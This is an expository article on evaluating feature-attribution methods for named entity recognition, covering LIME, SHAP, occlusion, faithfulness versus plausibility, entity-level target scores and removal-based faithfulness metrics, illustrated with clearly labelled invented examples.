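# Evaluating feature-attribution explanations for named entity recognition

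## Entity recognition, feature attribution and what it means to evaluate an explanation

Named entity recognition (NER) is the task of finding the names in a text and labelling each one with a type, such as person, organisation or location. Search engines and translation systems use it. Hospitals use it to extract drug names and symptoms from clinical notes, or to find the patient names that must be removed before researchers may read the notes. Modern NER systems are neural networks, which are accurate, but their output comes without an explanation. Feature attribution is a common way to explain a model's decision afterwards. It scores each word in the input for its contribution to that decision. Software usually displays the scores as a heat map, with stronger colour on the words that contributed more.

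Whether the scores are right is a separate question, and so is whether they help anyone. Most research on both questions concerns models that classify a whole text, for example a film review as "positive" or "negative". NER differs from this task in ways that matter for evaluation, starting with its output.

### The task and its tags

The running example is the sentence "Nicholas Romanov abdicated the throne in 1917", from *Interpretability Analysis for Named Entity Recognition to Understand System Predictions* (Agarwal, Yang and colleagues, 2020). *Recent Advances in Named Entity Recognition* (Keraghel, Morbieu and Nadif, 2024) represents a system's output as a set of triples (start, end, type). The correct output here is the single triple (1, 2, PER), which marks words 1 to 2 as a person's name.

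Most systems get there by tagging every word. Two tagging schemes are common:

| Scheme | Nicholas | Romanov | abdicated | the | throne | in | 1917 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIO | B-PER | I-PER | O | O | O | O | O |
| IOBES | B-PER | E-PER | O | O | O | O | O |

In BIO, B marks the first word of an entity, I a later word inside it, and O a word outside any entity. IOBES adds E for the last word of an entity and S for a single-word entity, so "Romanov" on its own would get S-PER rather than B-PER. Lample, Ballesteros and colleagues (*Neural Architectures for Named Entity Recognition*, 2016) saw no significant gain in accuracy from IOBES over BIO, but the choice of scheme changes which tag an attribution has to explain.

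A tagger that picks each tag independently can produce nonsense, such as an I-PER straight after a B-LOC. Many taggers therefore end in a conditional random field (CRF), a layer that scores whole sequences of tags. In the version of Lample and colleagues, the score of a tag sequence y for a sentence X is

s(X, y) = Σ P(i, yᵢ) + Σ A(yᵢ, yᵢ₊₁)

where P(i, yᵢ) is the network's score for tag yᵢ at word i, and A is a learned score for one tag following another. The model outputs the sequence with the highest total. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the network scores "Nicholas" 4.0 as B-PER and 2.5 as B-ORG, and "Romanov" 2.0 as I-PER and 2.3 as I-ORG. Tagging word by word gives B-PER I-ORG, which is not a legal entity. Now let A be +1 for staying within a type and −5 for switching type in mid-name. The totals are 7.0 for B-PER I-PER, 5.8 for B-ORG I-ORG and 1.3 for the illegal pair, so the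 person wins. "Romanov" ends up as I-PER because of the scores for "Nicholas". An attribution for one word's tag in such a model may therefore have to give credit to evidence about a neighbouring word's tag.

Adding a CRF has a modest effect on accuracy. A reproduction study, *End-to-end Sequence Labeling via Bi-directional LSTM-CNNs-CRF* (2025), found that it added 0.35 points of F1 (which combines precision and recall, here out of 100) on CoNLL-2003, the standard English news benchmark. In *Logits-Constrained Framework with RoBERTa for Ancient Chinese NER* (2025), adding a CRF to a pretrained transformer slightly improved results on one dataset and slightly worsened them on another.

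Tagging is no longer the only approach, since a large language model can instead write the sentence out again with brackets around the entities. Zhan, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition*, fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter open model to do this and reached an F1 of 93.85 on CoNLL-2003, against 91.70 for a tagger built on BERT, an older pretrained transformer. On biomedical text, their best language model scored about four points below the best specialised system. Taggers are easier to explain because they produce a score for every tag at every word, whereas a generated answer needs a separate attribution for each piece of text the model writes.

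### Name evidence and context evidence

Agarwal and colleagues list three clues that could lead a model to label "Nicholas Romanov" a person. "Nicholas" is a common first name, a capitalised word after it that ends in "-ov" is probably a Slavic surname, and only a person can abdicate a throne. The first two clues are name evidence, found in the words of the entity itself, and the third is context evidence, found in the words around it. The distinction goes back at least to 1993, when McDonald called the two kinds internal and external evidence.

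Context alone is sometimes enough to identify an entity's type. Whatever word replaces X, it is an organisation in "The CEO of X resigned" and a location in "The flight to X leaves in two hours". The Romanov sentence is a good test case because the name and the context both support the same tag, so a correct prediction doesn't show which of them the model used. A model that has memorised first names and a model that has learned that people abdicate will both output PER, but they will behave very differently on an unfamiliar name or on a ship named after Nicholas Romanov. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that the systems they tested relied mostly on recognising the name words and somewhat less on context.

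One would like an attribution to settle this for each individual decision.

### How attribution methods assign scores

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, a survey, define an attribution as a function that takes an input with d features and returns d numbers. They stress that it can explain only one scalar at a time. For the moment, let that target score be the probability that the model gives to "Nicholas Romanov" being a PER entity. (Getting one such number out of a tagger takes some choices of its own.)

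Several methods share a common form, which Güngör, Güngör and Uskudarli (2020), in *EXSEQREG*, an explanation method that they tried out on Turkish and Finnish NER, write as

g(z) = φ₀ + Σ φᵢzᵢ

Here g approximates the model's output on the reduced input, zᵢ is 1 if feature i stays in the input and 0 if the method removes it, φᵢ is the score of that feature, and φ₀ is the value of g when every feature is removed. Because g is additive, "abdicated" must contribute the same amount whether or not "Nicholas" is present. Real models are not generally additive, and the methods differ partly in how they assign additive scores to a non-additive model.

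Occlusion, the simplest attribution method, removes or masks one word at a time and records how far the target score falls. The software package *ferret* (2022) computes the same quantity under the name "leave-one-out".

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) makes many copies of the sentence with random words missing and runs the model on each. It then fits a linear model to the results, usually with more weight on the copies closest to the original, and uses its coefficients as the words' scores. Because the words are removed at random, two runs can give different scores.

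SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) borrows the Shapley value from game theory, a rule for dividing a payoff among players. It averages the effect of adding a word over all subsets S of the other words:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)]

where n is the number of words and f(S) is the target score when only the words in S are present. Seven words have 128 subsets and thirty have over a billion, so in practice the software samples.

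Gradient methods measure how much the target score would change if a word's embedding, the vector that represents the word inside the model, changed slightly. They take little compute, but an important word can have a gradient of zero if the model's response to it has levelled off. Integrated gradients addresses this by averaging the gradient along a straight path from an uninformative baseline, such as padding, to the real input, and multiplying the average by the difference between the input and the baseline.

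Attention weights set how much each word's representation in a transformer draws on the others. Using them as attribution scores requires no extra computation. Madsen and colleagues point to several papers that reach contradictory conclusions about whether they explain anything.

As Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *More Than Words*, note, the scores from SHAP and integrated gradients add up, together with φ₀, to the model's actual output. Occlusion scores need not, and the gap can be large. Treat the name and its context as just two features, and suppose that a model gives PER a probability of 0.95 with both present, 0.90 with the name alone, 0.80 with the context alone and 0.10 with neither. Occlusion scores the name at 0.95 − 0.80 = 0.15 and the context at 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05. On those figures hardly anything in the sentence matters. The Shapley values are

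- name: ½ [(0.90 − 0.10) + (0.95 − 0.80)] = 0.475
- context: ½ [(0.80 − 0.10) + (0.95 − 0.90)] = 0.375

which sum to 0.85, the whole distance from 0.10 to 0.95. Neither method has made an arithmetical error. Occlusion measures what happens if one piece of evidence goes missing while the other stays, and with two redundant clues the answer is "not much". Shapley values share the credit between them. Redundancy of this kind is normal in NER, where names tend to turn up in contexts that suit them, so the choice of method matters more than a user looking at a single heat map would guess.

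### Faithful and plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two ways to judge an explanation, which many earlier papers had conflated. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. An attribution is faithful if the high-scoring words are the ones the model relied on, and plausible if they are the ones a person would regard as good evidence.

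The two can differ completely. Here are invented heat maps for two models that both correctly tag "Nicholas Romanov" as PER. The figures are shares of the total score.

| | Nicholas | Romanov | abdicated | the | throne | in | 1917 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Map B | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.70 |

Map A is plausible because it highlights the name and the one verb that requires a person as its subject. But suppose that its model is in effect a memorised list of names. The probability of PER then stays at 0.97 if the sentence is changed to "Nicholas Romanov rusted in the rain in 1917". The map is unfaithful in this case because 60% of its attribution is on words that don't affect the prediction.

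Map B is implausible, because a year is no reason to call anything a person, but it is faithful to its model. The model learned from biographical notes in which a sentence with a year at the end nearly always opens with somebody's name. Deleting "in 1917" lowers the probability from 0.96 to 0.30, while replacing the name with "Copper Sulphate" lowers it only to 0.90. Map B is the more valuable of the two maps because it exposes a fault that is not apparent from the correct output.

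Jacovi and Goldberg consider a plausible but unfaithful explanation potentially the worst case. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They also argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree. Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so in practice evaluators need to judge whether it is faithful enough for a given model, task and kind of input.

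### What the three kinds of evaluation ask

Quantitative tests measure an explanation without asking people for their opinion of it. Some check whether the attribution scores predict the model's behaviour, for instance by deleting the top-scoring words, as in the "rusted in the rain" check but over a whole dataset. Others compare the scores with a reference, which is difficult because for most real models there is no agreed list of what the model used.

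In qualitative inspection, an expert reads a set of attributions and judges whether they make sense. For example, a linguist might check whether a Turkish tagger gives weight to the case ending that marks a place. Human-judgement studies systematically collect responses from a group of people to measure whether people agree with the attributions or can use them to do things such as predict the model's output or catch its mistakes.

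A good result on any one of these is not necessarily a good result in general. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because anyone who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. On their view, human approval measures only plausibility. Nor does an explanation have to be faithful to help its users. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions, because the implausible heat maps would alert them to errors, but the highlighting would be unrelated to how the model reached its output.

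Which property matters most depends on who is using the explanation. A developer debugging a tagger needs faithfulness, so Map B is the more useful one. A clinician checking the drug names that a system has extracted from a patient's notes can read the notes herself, but she wants to know quickly which extractions to doubt. An attribution she can't understand is useless to her, and one that always looks sensible is dangerous, because it will also look sensible when the drug is wrong. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Medical Named Entity Recognition with Stability and Boundary Awareness*, make the clinical case for explaining individual entities, and object that LIME is unstable and that SHAP needs too much computation for tagging. Yet they found LIME more stable than their objection suggests. After small changes to the input, the ranking of words correlated with the original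 ranking at 0.88 for LIME and 0.90 for SHAP. Even a stable method may not be faithful, since it could return the same wrong scores every time.

Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, interviewed 15 practitioners and researchers. Their reasons for wanting explanations included debugging, regulation and doctors' reluctance to trust a model that doesn't explain its predictions. Eight used SHAP, seven LIME and six gradient methods. Eleven said the methods they had were not sufficient for their purposes, though 15 volunteers are too few to generalise from. Participants also complained that they had no standard way to tell whether an explanation was good, and no benchmarks for comparing explanations from different methods.

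## Choosing what an entity attribution explains

A film-review classifier outputs one probability for an attribution method to divide among the words, but a tagger has no such obvious target. For the seven words of "Nicholas Romanov abdicated the throne in 1917", a BIO tagger with four entity types computes 63 tag scores, nine at each word, and then outputs a sequence. Any attribution method needs a single target score, which the user has to choose or construct. Software often sets this target without reporting it, so two heat maps of the same entity may differ only because they explain different scores.

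### Possible target scores

The easiest target to explain is the probability of one tag at one word. The *ferret* paper listed token classification as future work, and Ferret's *Tasks Documentation* now includes NER. Its example explains the tag I-LOC at the word "York" in "My name is John and I live in New York", and the user must specify both the tag and the word. *xDBTagger* (2022), a natural-language interface to databases, similarly adapts LIME by treating each word in the sequence as its own classification problem. Villarroya's 2018 thesis at the University of Amsterdam took the same approach when applying LIME to NER.

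Güngör and colleagues object to Villarroya's approach because the tags within an entity depend on each other. In the CRF example from the previous section, the network's scores for "Romanov" alone would give PER a probability of 0.43 against ORG, but the model output I-PER. An attribution for the 0.43 would explain a slight preference for ORG that the model's output does not reflect.

The other extreme is to explain the whole tag sequence. In *Investigating how well contextual features are captured*, Chawla, Sahu and Anand (2017) replaced one context word at a time with a random vector and measured how much less likely the correct sequence became. This target accounts for the dependence between tags, but it gives each context word a single score for all entities. In "The CEO of Acme flew to Oslo", "CEO" would get the same score for Acme as for Oslo.

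Three targets fall between these extremes. The first is the mean probability of the correct tag across the words in the entity span. The second is the probability that the whole span has the entity type, which for a tagger without a CRF is the product of the words' tag probabilities. The third is a contrast, such as the log ratio of the span's PER probability to its ORG probability.

To see how they behave, take four imaginary taggers without a CRF and only two entity types. Here are their probabilities for PER, ORG and O (with B- and I- left out):

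| What the tagger outputs | Nicholas: PER / ORG / O | Romanov: PER / ORG / O |
|---|---|---|
| Correct entity | 0.95 / 0.03 / 0.02 | 0.90 / 0.04 / 0.06 |
| Boundary error: only "Nicholas" is a PER | 0.95 / 0.03 / 0.02 | 0.10 / 0.02 / 0.88 |
| Type error: the name is an ORG | 0.30 / 0.65 / 0.05 | 0.35 / 0.60 / 0.05 |
| Missed entity | 0.15 / 0.03 / 0.82 | 0.10 / 0.02 / 0.88 |

The target scores for "Nicholas Romanov is a PER" come out as follows.

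| | First word | Mean | Whole span | PER against ORG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct entity | 0.95 | 0.925 | 0.855 | 6.6 |
| Boundary error | 0.95 | 0.525 | 0.095 | 5.1 |
| Type error | 0.30 | 0.325 | 0.105 | −1.3 |
| Missed entity | 0.15 | 0.125 | 0.015 | 3.2 |

The first-word target does not reflect the boundary error. The mean does, but it gives both words equal weight. Suppose removing one context word lowered the PER probability of "Nicholas" by 0.20, and removing another raised that of "Romanov" by 0.20. The mean would fall by 0.10 in the first case and rise by 0.10 in the second, while the whole-span probability would fall by 0.02 in the first and rise by 0.19 in the second. The whole-span probability is therefore the better target for finding out why the tagger cut the name short, since it responds mostly to evidence about "Romanov", the word the tagger got wrong.

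The contrast between PER and ORG is suited to explaining type errors. A capital letter may raise both scores, and the contrast cancels that shared effect, leaving the evidence that separates the two types. But for the missed entity, this contrast is 3.2 in favour of PER, even though the tagger found no entity. Contrasting PER with O instead gives −3.9, in favour of O. A contrast is informative only if one of its two labels is the one the model output.

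Missed entities also have no predicted span to click on, so only someone who already knows the right answer can ask for an explanation. If the whole-span probability is only 0.015, removing a helpful word can't lower it by more than 0.015. It makes more sense to explain the high probability of O, or to use log probabilities.

Chawla and colleagues also used a contrast, between the score of an entity word's true tag and the average score of all the false tags. They divide the difference by that average, which is risky because the average can be close to zero. In one of their biomedical sentences, "in" gets a score of 80.7 for a cell type, while most of the other words score close to zero. Either the preposition dominates the decision or the denominator was tiny, and we can't tell which from the score alone. Using the difference without dividing it avoids this problem.

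After fixing the tag and the word, an evaluator must still choose whether to explain the tag's probability or the raw score behind it (the logit). The probability of PER can rise just because the score of ORG fell. For this reason, *Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025), a software library for explaining transformers, defaults to logits. Its attribution tools cover whole-text classification and text generation, but not token classification, so a user with a tagger would have to build the target first.

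### EXSEQREG: features inside the entity

Güngör and colleagues built EXSEQREG around a region, their term for the list of word positions that belong to one prediction. In NER, the region is an entity span, such as the four-word location "Ali Sami Yen Stadyumu", a stadium name in one of their Turkish examples. Their tagger takes morphological tags as input, such as grammatical case and number, and EXSEQREG scores these tags rather than words.

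The method first has to turn the tagging of a region into a choice between types. IOBES has four tags per type plus O, so K types and N words allow (4K + 1)^N sequences. With three types and four words that makes 13⁴, or 28,561. EXSEQREG keeps only the sequences in which a single entity fills the region exactly, or in which every word is O. Just four survive here: B-I-I-E for each of the three types, and O-O-O-O. It adds up the network's scores along each surviving path and normalises them:

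P(k) = exp(score(k)) / Σ exp(score(k′))

In the CRF example, the totals are 4.0 + 2.0 = 6.0 for PER and 2.5 + 2.3 = 4.8 for ORG. With no other candidates, P(PER) is 0.77, which agrees with the model's output, unlike the 0.43 for "Romanov" alone. The formula uses only the network's score for each word, so it appears to leave out the CRF's transition scores. This doesn't affect the result here because both paths get the same +1, but a CRF can learn different transition scores for different entity types.

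Güngör and colleagues justify the filter on the grounds that their trained model consistently gives the discarded sequences very low probabilities. This works only when the model gets the boundaries right, because otherwise the filter discards the sequence that the model output. For the four imaginary taggers, the normalised probabilities of PER are 0.997 for the correct entity, 0.839 for the boundary error, 0.211 for the type error and 0.020 for the missed entity. Someone looking only at this target would hardly notice that the boundary-error tagger had dropped half the name.

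It also matters whether "no entity" counts as a class. The Finnish experiment includes it as a tenth class, while the Turkish one lists only the three entity types. Leaving that class out raises the normalised probability for the missed entity from 0.020 to 0.96.

Next comes the perturbation. Unlike LIME, EXSEQREG removes one feature at a time, from every word in the region that has it, and records the change in each P(k). Each altered input becomes a row of a matrix C. A feature gets 1 if it was present and stayed, −1 if it was present and the method removed it, and 0 if the region never had it. LIME's own coding uses 0 both for a removed feature and for one that was never there. A final row, all 1s for the features present, represents the untouched input, where the change is zero. Ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large coefficients) then finds the scores e that minimise

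‖Δp − Ce‖² + ‖e‖²

where Δp is the list of probability changes for the type in question.

Güngör and colleagues illustrate this with a toy sentiment task that has two features, "Non-emotional" and "Emotional". Removing "Non-emotional" raises the probability of the label "Positive" by 0.3, and removing "Emotional" lowers it by 0.1. The rows of C are therefore (−1, 1), (1, −1) and (1, 1), and the changes are 0.3, −0.1 and 0. Setting the derivatives to zero gives two equations:

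4e₁ − e₂ = −0.4

−e₁ + 4e₂ = 0.4

Adding them gives e₂ = −e₁, so 5e₁ = −0.4, and the scores are −0.08 for "Non-emotional" and 0.08 for "Emotional".

Removing "Non-emotional" had three times the effect of removing "Emotional", yet the two scores are the same size. This happens because the coding also puts a 1 in every row for each feature that stayed, so each score depends on all the removals. The effect can be worse with three features. If removing them one at a time lowers the probability by 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, the same regression gives scores of 0.02, −0.06 and −0.06. The second and third features supported the prediction but get negative scores because they supported it less than the first did.

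The scores within a region always have the same order that plain occlusion would give, so their ranking is reliable, but their signs are not. Güngör and colleagues do interpret the signs. In a Finnish example, they take the negative scores of the singular and the genitive to mean that these features lower the probability of a product name. That may be true, but the regression doesn't establish it.

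### AutoTriggER: phrases outside the entity

Lee, Selvam and colleagues (2021) designed *AutoTriggER* to find entity triggers without paying people to mark them, and then to use those triggers to train a better tagger. The extraction step is itself an attribution method.

It first runs a parser that divides the sentence into nested phrases. Every phrase is a candidate trigger unless it contains the entity. In the Romanov sentence, "abdicated the throne in 1917", "the throne" and "in 1917" would all qualify, but the full sentence would not. Each candidate must be an unbroken run of words, so the parser can't propose "had … dinner at" as the trigger in "We had a fantastic dinner at Sunnongdan", though a person can mark it.

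Lee and colleagues then train a plain token classifier, without a CRF, and use the mean target: the average probability of the correct tag over the entity's words. The importance of a phrase p to an entity e in a sentence x is the fall in this mean when padding replaces the phrase:

φ(p, x, e) = s(x, e) − s(x without p, e)

This is occlusion, which tends to handle redundant clues poorly. If "the throne" is hidden, "abdicated" still indicates a person, so the target might fall by only 0.02. To address this, the method varies the words around the phrase, a technique taken from an earlier algorithm called sampling and occlusion. A language model trained on the same data generates 20 alternative contexts, and the method averages the fall over them. For the entity "Cary Moon" and the phrase "the next mayor", the surrounding "won't be" and "of Seattle" might become "will be" and "of LA".

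In an invented example with three contexts instead of 20, hiding "the throne" lowers the model's output by 0.20 in "left the throne in 1917", by 0.14 in "restored the throne in 1850", and by 0.02 in "abdicated the throne in 1920". The last of these is the sentence the model tagged. The average is 0.12, so sampling finds evidence that plain occlusion overlooks. But the average describes the phrase's typical effect across similar sentences, which here is much larger than its effect in the tagged sentence. The average is better for teaching a new tagger which phrases are useful, but I would not give it to a developer trying to explain one particular mistake.

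Finally, the method keeps the k phrases with the highest scores. Lee and colleagues tried values of k from 1 to 10 and got the best results with 2. They also got better results with parser phrases than with random spans or phrases built from grammatical dependencies. Both comparisons used the F1 of the tagger trained on the triggers, which does not test faithfulness. Taking the top two phrases always yields two triggers, even if the model is in effect a memorised list of names. The scores would be near zero in that case, so anyone using this method as an explanation should keep the scores as well as the phrases.

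EXSEQREG and AutoTriggER thus explain different parts of the input. EXSEQREG ranks features inside the name while holding the context fixed, whereas AutoTriggER leaves the name in place and ranks phrases around it, as Chawla and colleagues did with single context words. If EXSEQREG ranks a case ending highly and AutoTriggER ranks "the throne" highly, both could be right. But neither can show whether the name or the context mattered more, because each scores only one of them. Güngör and colleagues acknowledge this gap and leave perturbing the context to future work. Comparing the two kinds of evidence requires one method, one target score, and scores for every word in the sentence.

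### From word pieces to words and spans

Transformers usually read words in pieces. A tokenizer might split "Romanov" into "Roman" and "ov", and the attribution method may then score each piece separately. Poché and colleagues find such pieces hard to interpret and say that their library, Interpreto, uses whole words by default. However, Interpreto's *attribution walkthrough* gives all tokens as the default, so it is worth setting the level explicitly. Methods that hide parts of the input can hide a whole word at once. Gradient methods score each piece, so the user has to choose how to combine the scores.

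Summing the scores of a word's pieces can rank words differently from averaging them. Suppose "Nicholas" is one piece with a score of 0.30, while "Romanov" is split into "Roman", which scores 0.18, and "ov", which scores 0.16. Summing gives "Romanov" 0.34 and puts it first, whereas averaging gives it 0.17 and puts "Nicholas" well ahead. Summing is the natural choice for integrated gradients because the word scores still add up to the change in the target. Averaging also puts rare words, such as unfamiliar surnames, at a disadvantage because tokenizers split them. However, a sum can be close to zero even when each piece had a sizeable effect, for example if one scores 0.18 and the other −0.16.

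The choice between summing and averaging comes up again when word scores are combined to compare the name with its context. Map A from the previous section gave 0.20 to each word of the name, 0.45 to "abdicated" and 0.15 to "throne". If the scores are summed, the context scores higher than the name, 0.60 to 0.40. If they are averaged per word, the name scores higher, 0.20 to 0.12, because three of the five context words ("the", "in" and "1917") score zero. A statement like "this model relies mostly on context" therefore has no clear meaning unless the reader knows which calculation produced it.

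Li and colleagues summarise the scores within a span using three measures designed for medical entities. The first, the boundary ratio, is the share of the entity's total weight that falls on its first and last tokens. The second is the average weight of the boundary tokens minus that of the inner tokens, and the third is the average absolute weight over the whole span. On Chinese dermatology texts, SHAP did better than LIME on all three, with a boundary ratio of 0.68 against 0.63, a difference of 0.50 against 0.27, and an average weight of 1.28 against 1.13.

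I'm not convinced that a higher score is better. "Nicholas Romanov" has only a first and a last token, so its boundary ratio is 1 whatever the explanation, and the subtraction is undefined because there are no inner tokens. An attribution spread evenly over an entity scores 0.67 on the ratio if the entity has three tokens and 0.50 if it has four. More fundamentally, a model may well identify a disease from a word in the middle of its name, and an explanation that faithfully reported this would score lower.

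### When a language model writes the entities

A generative model might output "[Nicholas Romanov | PER] abdicated the throne in 1917". As Poché and colleagues explain, the attributions then form a table with a row of input scores for every output token. Conveniently, the bracketed format makes different errors show up at different tokens. For a missed entity, the target is the probability of an opening bracket at the point where the model output "Nicholas" instead. For a boundary error, it is the probability of the bar that ends the name, and for a type error, the probability of the label "PER". Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens from the opening bracket to the closing one gives a rough equivalent of the whole-span target.

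Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *TokenShapley*, argue for explaining individual names, years and numbers in a model's answer, since a sentence may contain several facts with different sources. They find the places in the input whose preceding text most resembles the text before the generated token, let the words found there vote on what comes next, and use Shapley values to divide the credit for a correct vote. The scores therefore explain this vote rather than the model's own probability. An input word can earn positive credit only if it is identical to the generated one. For the output word "Romanov", the method can point to "Romanov" in the input, which is useful for checking that the model didn't invent the name, but it can never point to "abdicated". For the label "PER", which doesn't occur in the sentence, no word can get a positive score.

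Explaining the label may also understate how much the name in the input mattered. By the time the model writes "PER", it has already copied out "Nicholas Romanov" and can read the name from its own output. Hiding the name in the input then has little effect on the label, so an attribution may give it a low score. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, criticise the usual practice of summing the input's direct effects on each output token, because it ignores effects that pass through previously generated tokens.

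Their method, CAGE, keeps those indirect effects. For each generated token, it sets negative scores to zero, scales the rest to sum to 1, and then traces influence back along every path to the input. Suppose we treat the name as one unit, and "PER" gets 0.2 of its weight from the name in the input, 0.1 from "abdicated" and 0.7 from the copied name. Suppose also that the copied name gets 0.9 of its weight from the name in the input and 0.1 from "abdicated". The usual method gives 0.2 for the name and 0.1 for "abdicated", a ratio of two to one. CAGE gives 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.83 for the name and 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.17 for "abdicated", a ratio of nearly five to one.

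Walker and Ewetz report average gains in faithfulness of up to 40% on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with three to eight billion parameters. However, removing negative scores also removes evidence against a label, which is a real loss if the question is why the model chose PER over ORG. Their tests used multi-step retrieval and chain-of-thought reasoning, where much of the influence passes through earlier output. It is not yet known how much the graph would improve explanations of extracted entities.

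## Testing faithfulness by removing or keeping words

If an attribution has found the words that a tagger relied on, hiding those words should change the output, and hiding the other words should not. Most automatic tests of faithfulness use this idea. They need no human labels and work on any model that returns a score. The standard version comes from *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven text datasets ranging from film reviews to clinical trial reports, none of which involves entities. DeYoung and colleagues describe how to measure faithfulness as an open question and offer their metrics as a first attempt.

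### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Both metrics start from a rationale r, usually the k words with the highest attribution scores. Let p(x) be the target score on the full input x. Then

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

Higher comprehensiveness is better, because removing the real evidence should lower the model's confidence. Lower sufficiency is better, because it measures how much confidence the model loses when it sees only the rationale, so a perfectly sufficient rationale scores zero. Both scores can be negative. Negative comprehensiveness means that the model was more confident without the rationale. Negative sufficiency means that it was more confident with the rationale alone than with the full text, perhaps because the hidden words included evidence against the label. LIME's average sufficiency was −0.079 on one of ERASER's reading-comprehension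 datasets.

In a hypothetical example, a model might assign PER to the name in "Nicholas Romanov abdicated the throne in 1917" with probability 0.98 when the full sentence is visible, 0.95 with only the name, 0.90 with only the context and 0.10 with neither.

| Rationale | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Name | 0.98 − 0.90 = 0.08 | 0.98 − 0.95 = 0.03 |
| Context | 0.98 − 0.95 = 0.03 | 0.98 − 0.90 = 0.08 |

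Judged by sufficiency, both rationales are excellent. Judged by comprehensiveness, both are poor, as if neither the name nor the context had much to do with the decision, even though hiding both costs 0.88. As with occlusion, the rest of the sentence stays in place, and here the rest is enough. (With only two groups of words, removing one is the same as keeping the other, so the four cells contain just two different numbers.)

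Two more invented taggers show why the scores belong together:

| Tagger | Everything | Name only | Context only | Neither | Name's comprehensiveness | Name's sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either clue is enough | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Memorised list of names | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.01 |
| Needs both clues | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.73 | 0.68 |

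The first and second taggers have almost the same sufficiency, and the second and third have almost the same comprehensiveness, so both metrics are needed to distinguish all three. *Lost in Interpretation* (2026), a study of explanations across languages, also interprets the two together. If evidence is sufficient but has low comprehensiveness, the model can predict the label from that evidence alone, but it could have reached the same label from other cues.

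This kind of redundancy also occurs in real models. *Double Trouble* (2021) gives the example of a sentiment classifier that labels "Enormously entertaining for moviegoers of any age" as "positive" with a confidence of 1.0. Deleting any single word leaves the confidence at 1.0, so every one-word rationale has a comprehensiveness of zero.

An evaluator can check for redundancy directly by measuring the interaction between the two groups, which is their joint effect minus the sum of their separate effects. For the first tagger this is 0.88 − 0.85 − 0.80 = −0.77, and the negative sign indicates overlap. The interaction is −0.01 for the name list and +0.53 for the tagger that needs both clues. Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, found that interaction indices could detect redundant evidence even in a commercial model that rounds its probabilities to two decimals. Their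 models choose among options that the user describes in text, so the result is about classification, but the same calculation applies to an entity's target score. Shapley values would instead divide the credit between the two clues.

### Several rationale sizes

An attribution ranks every word, so somebody has to decide how many words count as the rationale. DeYoung and colleagues first set k to the average length of the human rationales in each dataset. They also average over several sizes, a measure they call the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

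AOPC = 1/(|B| + 1) · Σ [p(x) − p(x without r_k)], summed from k = 0 to |B|

Here B is a list of sizes and r_k is the rationale at the k-th size, with nothing removed at k = 0. A higher average is again better, except for sufficiency, where lower is better. ERASER uses the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. Those percentages suit its film reviews, which average 774 tokens. In a seven-word sentence, 1%, 5% and 10% are each less than one word, so for NER it makes more sense to remove one word, then two, then three.

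The order matters even when the words are the same. In this invented example, two rankings both place "Nicholas", "Romanov" and "abdicated" in the top three:

| PER probability after masking | No words | Top 1 | Top 2 | Top 3 | AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nicholas, Romanov, abdicated | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Nicholas, abdicated, Romanov | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.29 |

The second ranking scores better because it damages both clues by the second step. Averaging partly fixes the redundancy problem, since the larger rationales eventually cover both clues. But it also gives higher scores to rankings that alternate between clues than to those that finish one clue before starting the other, and it isn't obvious that alternating is more faithful.

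A deletion score measures nearly the same thing as AOPC, except that smaller is better. The evaluator masks words in order of importance and takes the area under the curve of the remaining probability. Averaging the four probabilities in each row gives 0.78 for the first ranking and 0.69 for the second, each equal to 0.98 minus that ranking's AOPC. An insertion score starts from a fully masked input and restores words in order of importance. A larger area is better, because good rationales should bring the probability back quickly.

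Some papers count changed labels instead of measuring probabilities, which can reverse whether a higher or lower score is better. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) scores comprehensiveness as the share of cases where removing the top words changes the prediction, and sufficiency as the share where keeping only those words preserves it, so higher is better for both. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, plot the rate of changed labels as they remove or add 5% of the tokens at a time. Brom and Weigang, by contrast, treat a smaller deletion area as better.

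| Metric | Measured by probability | Measured by label |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Higher fall is better | More changed labels is better |
| Sufficiency | Lower fall is better | More preserved labels is better |
| Deletion | Smaller area is better | Larger area under the rate of changes is better |
| Insertion | Larger area is better | Smaller area under the rate of changes is better |

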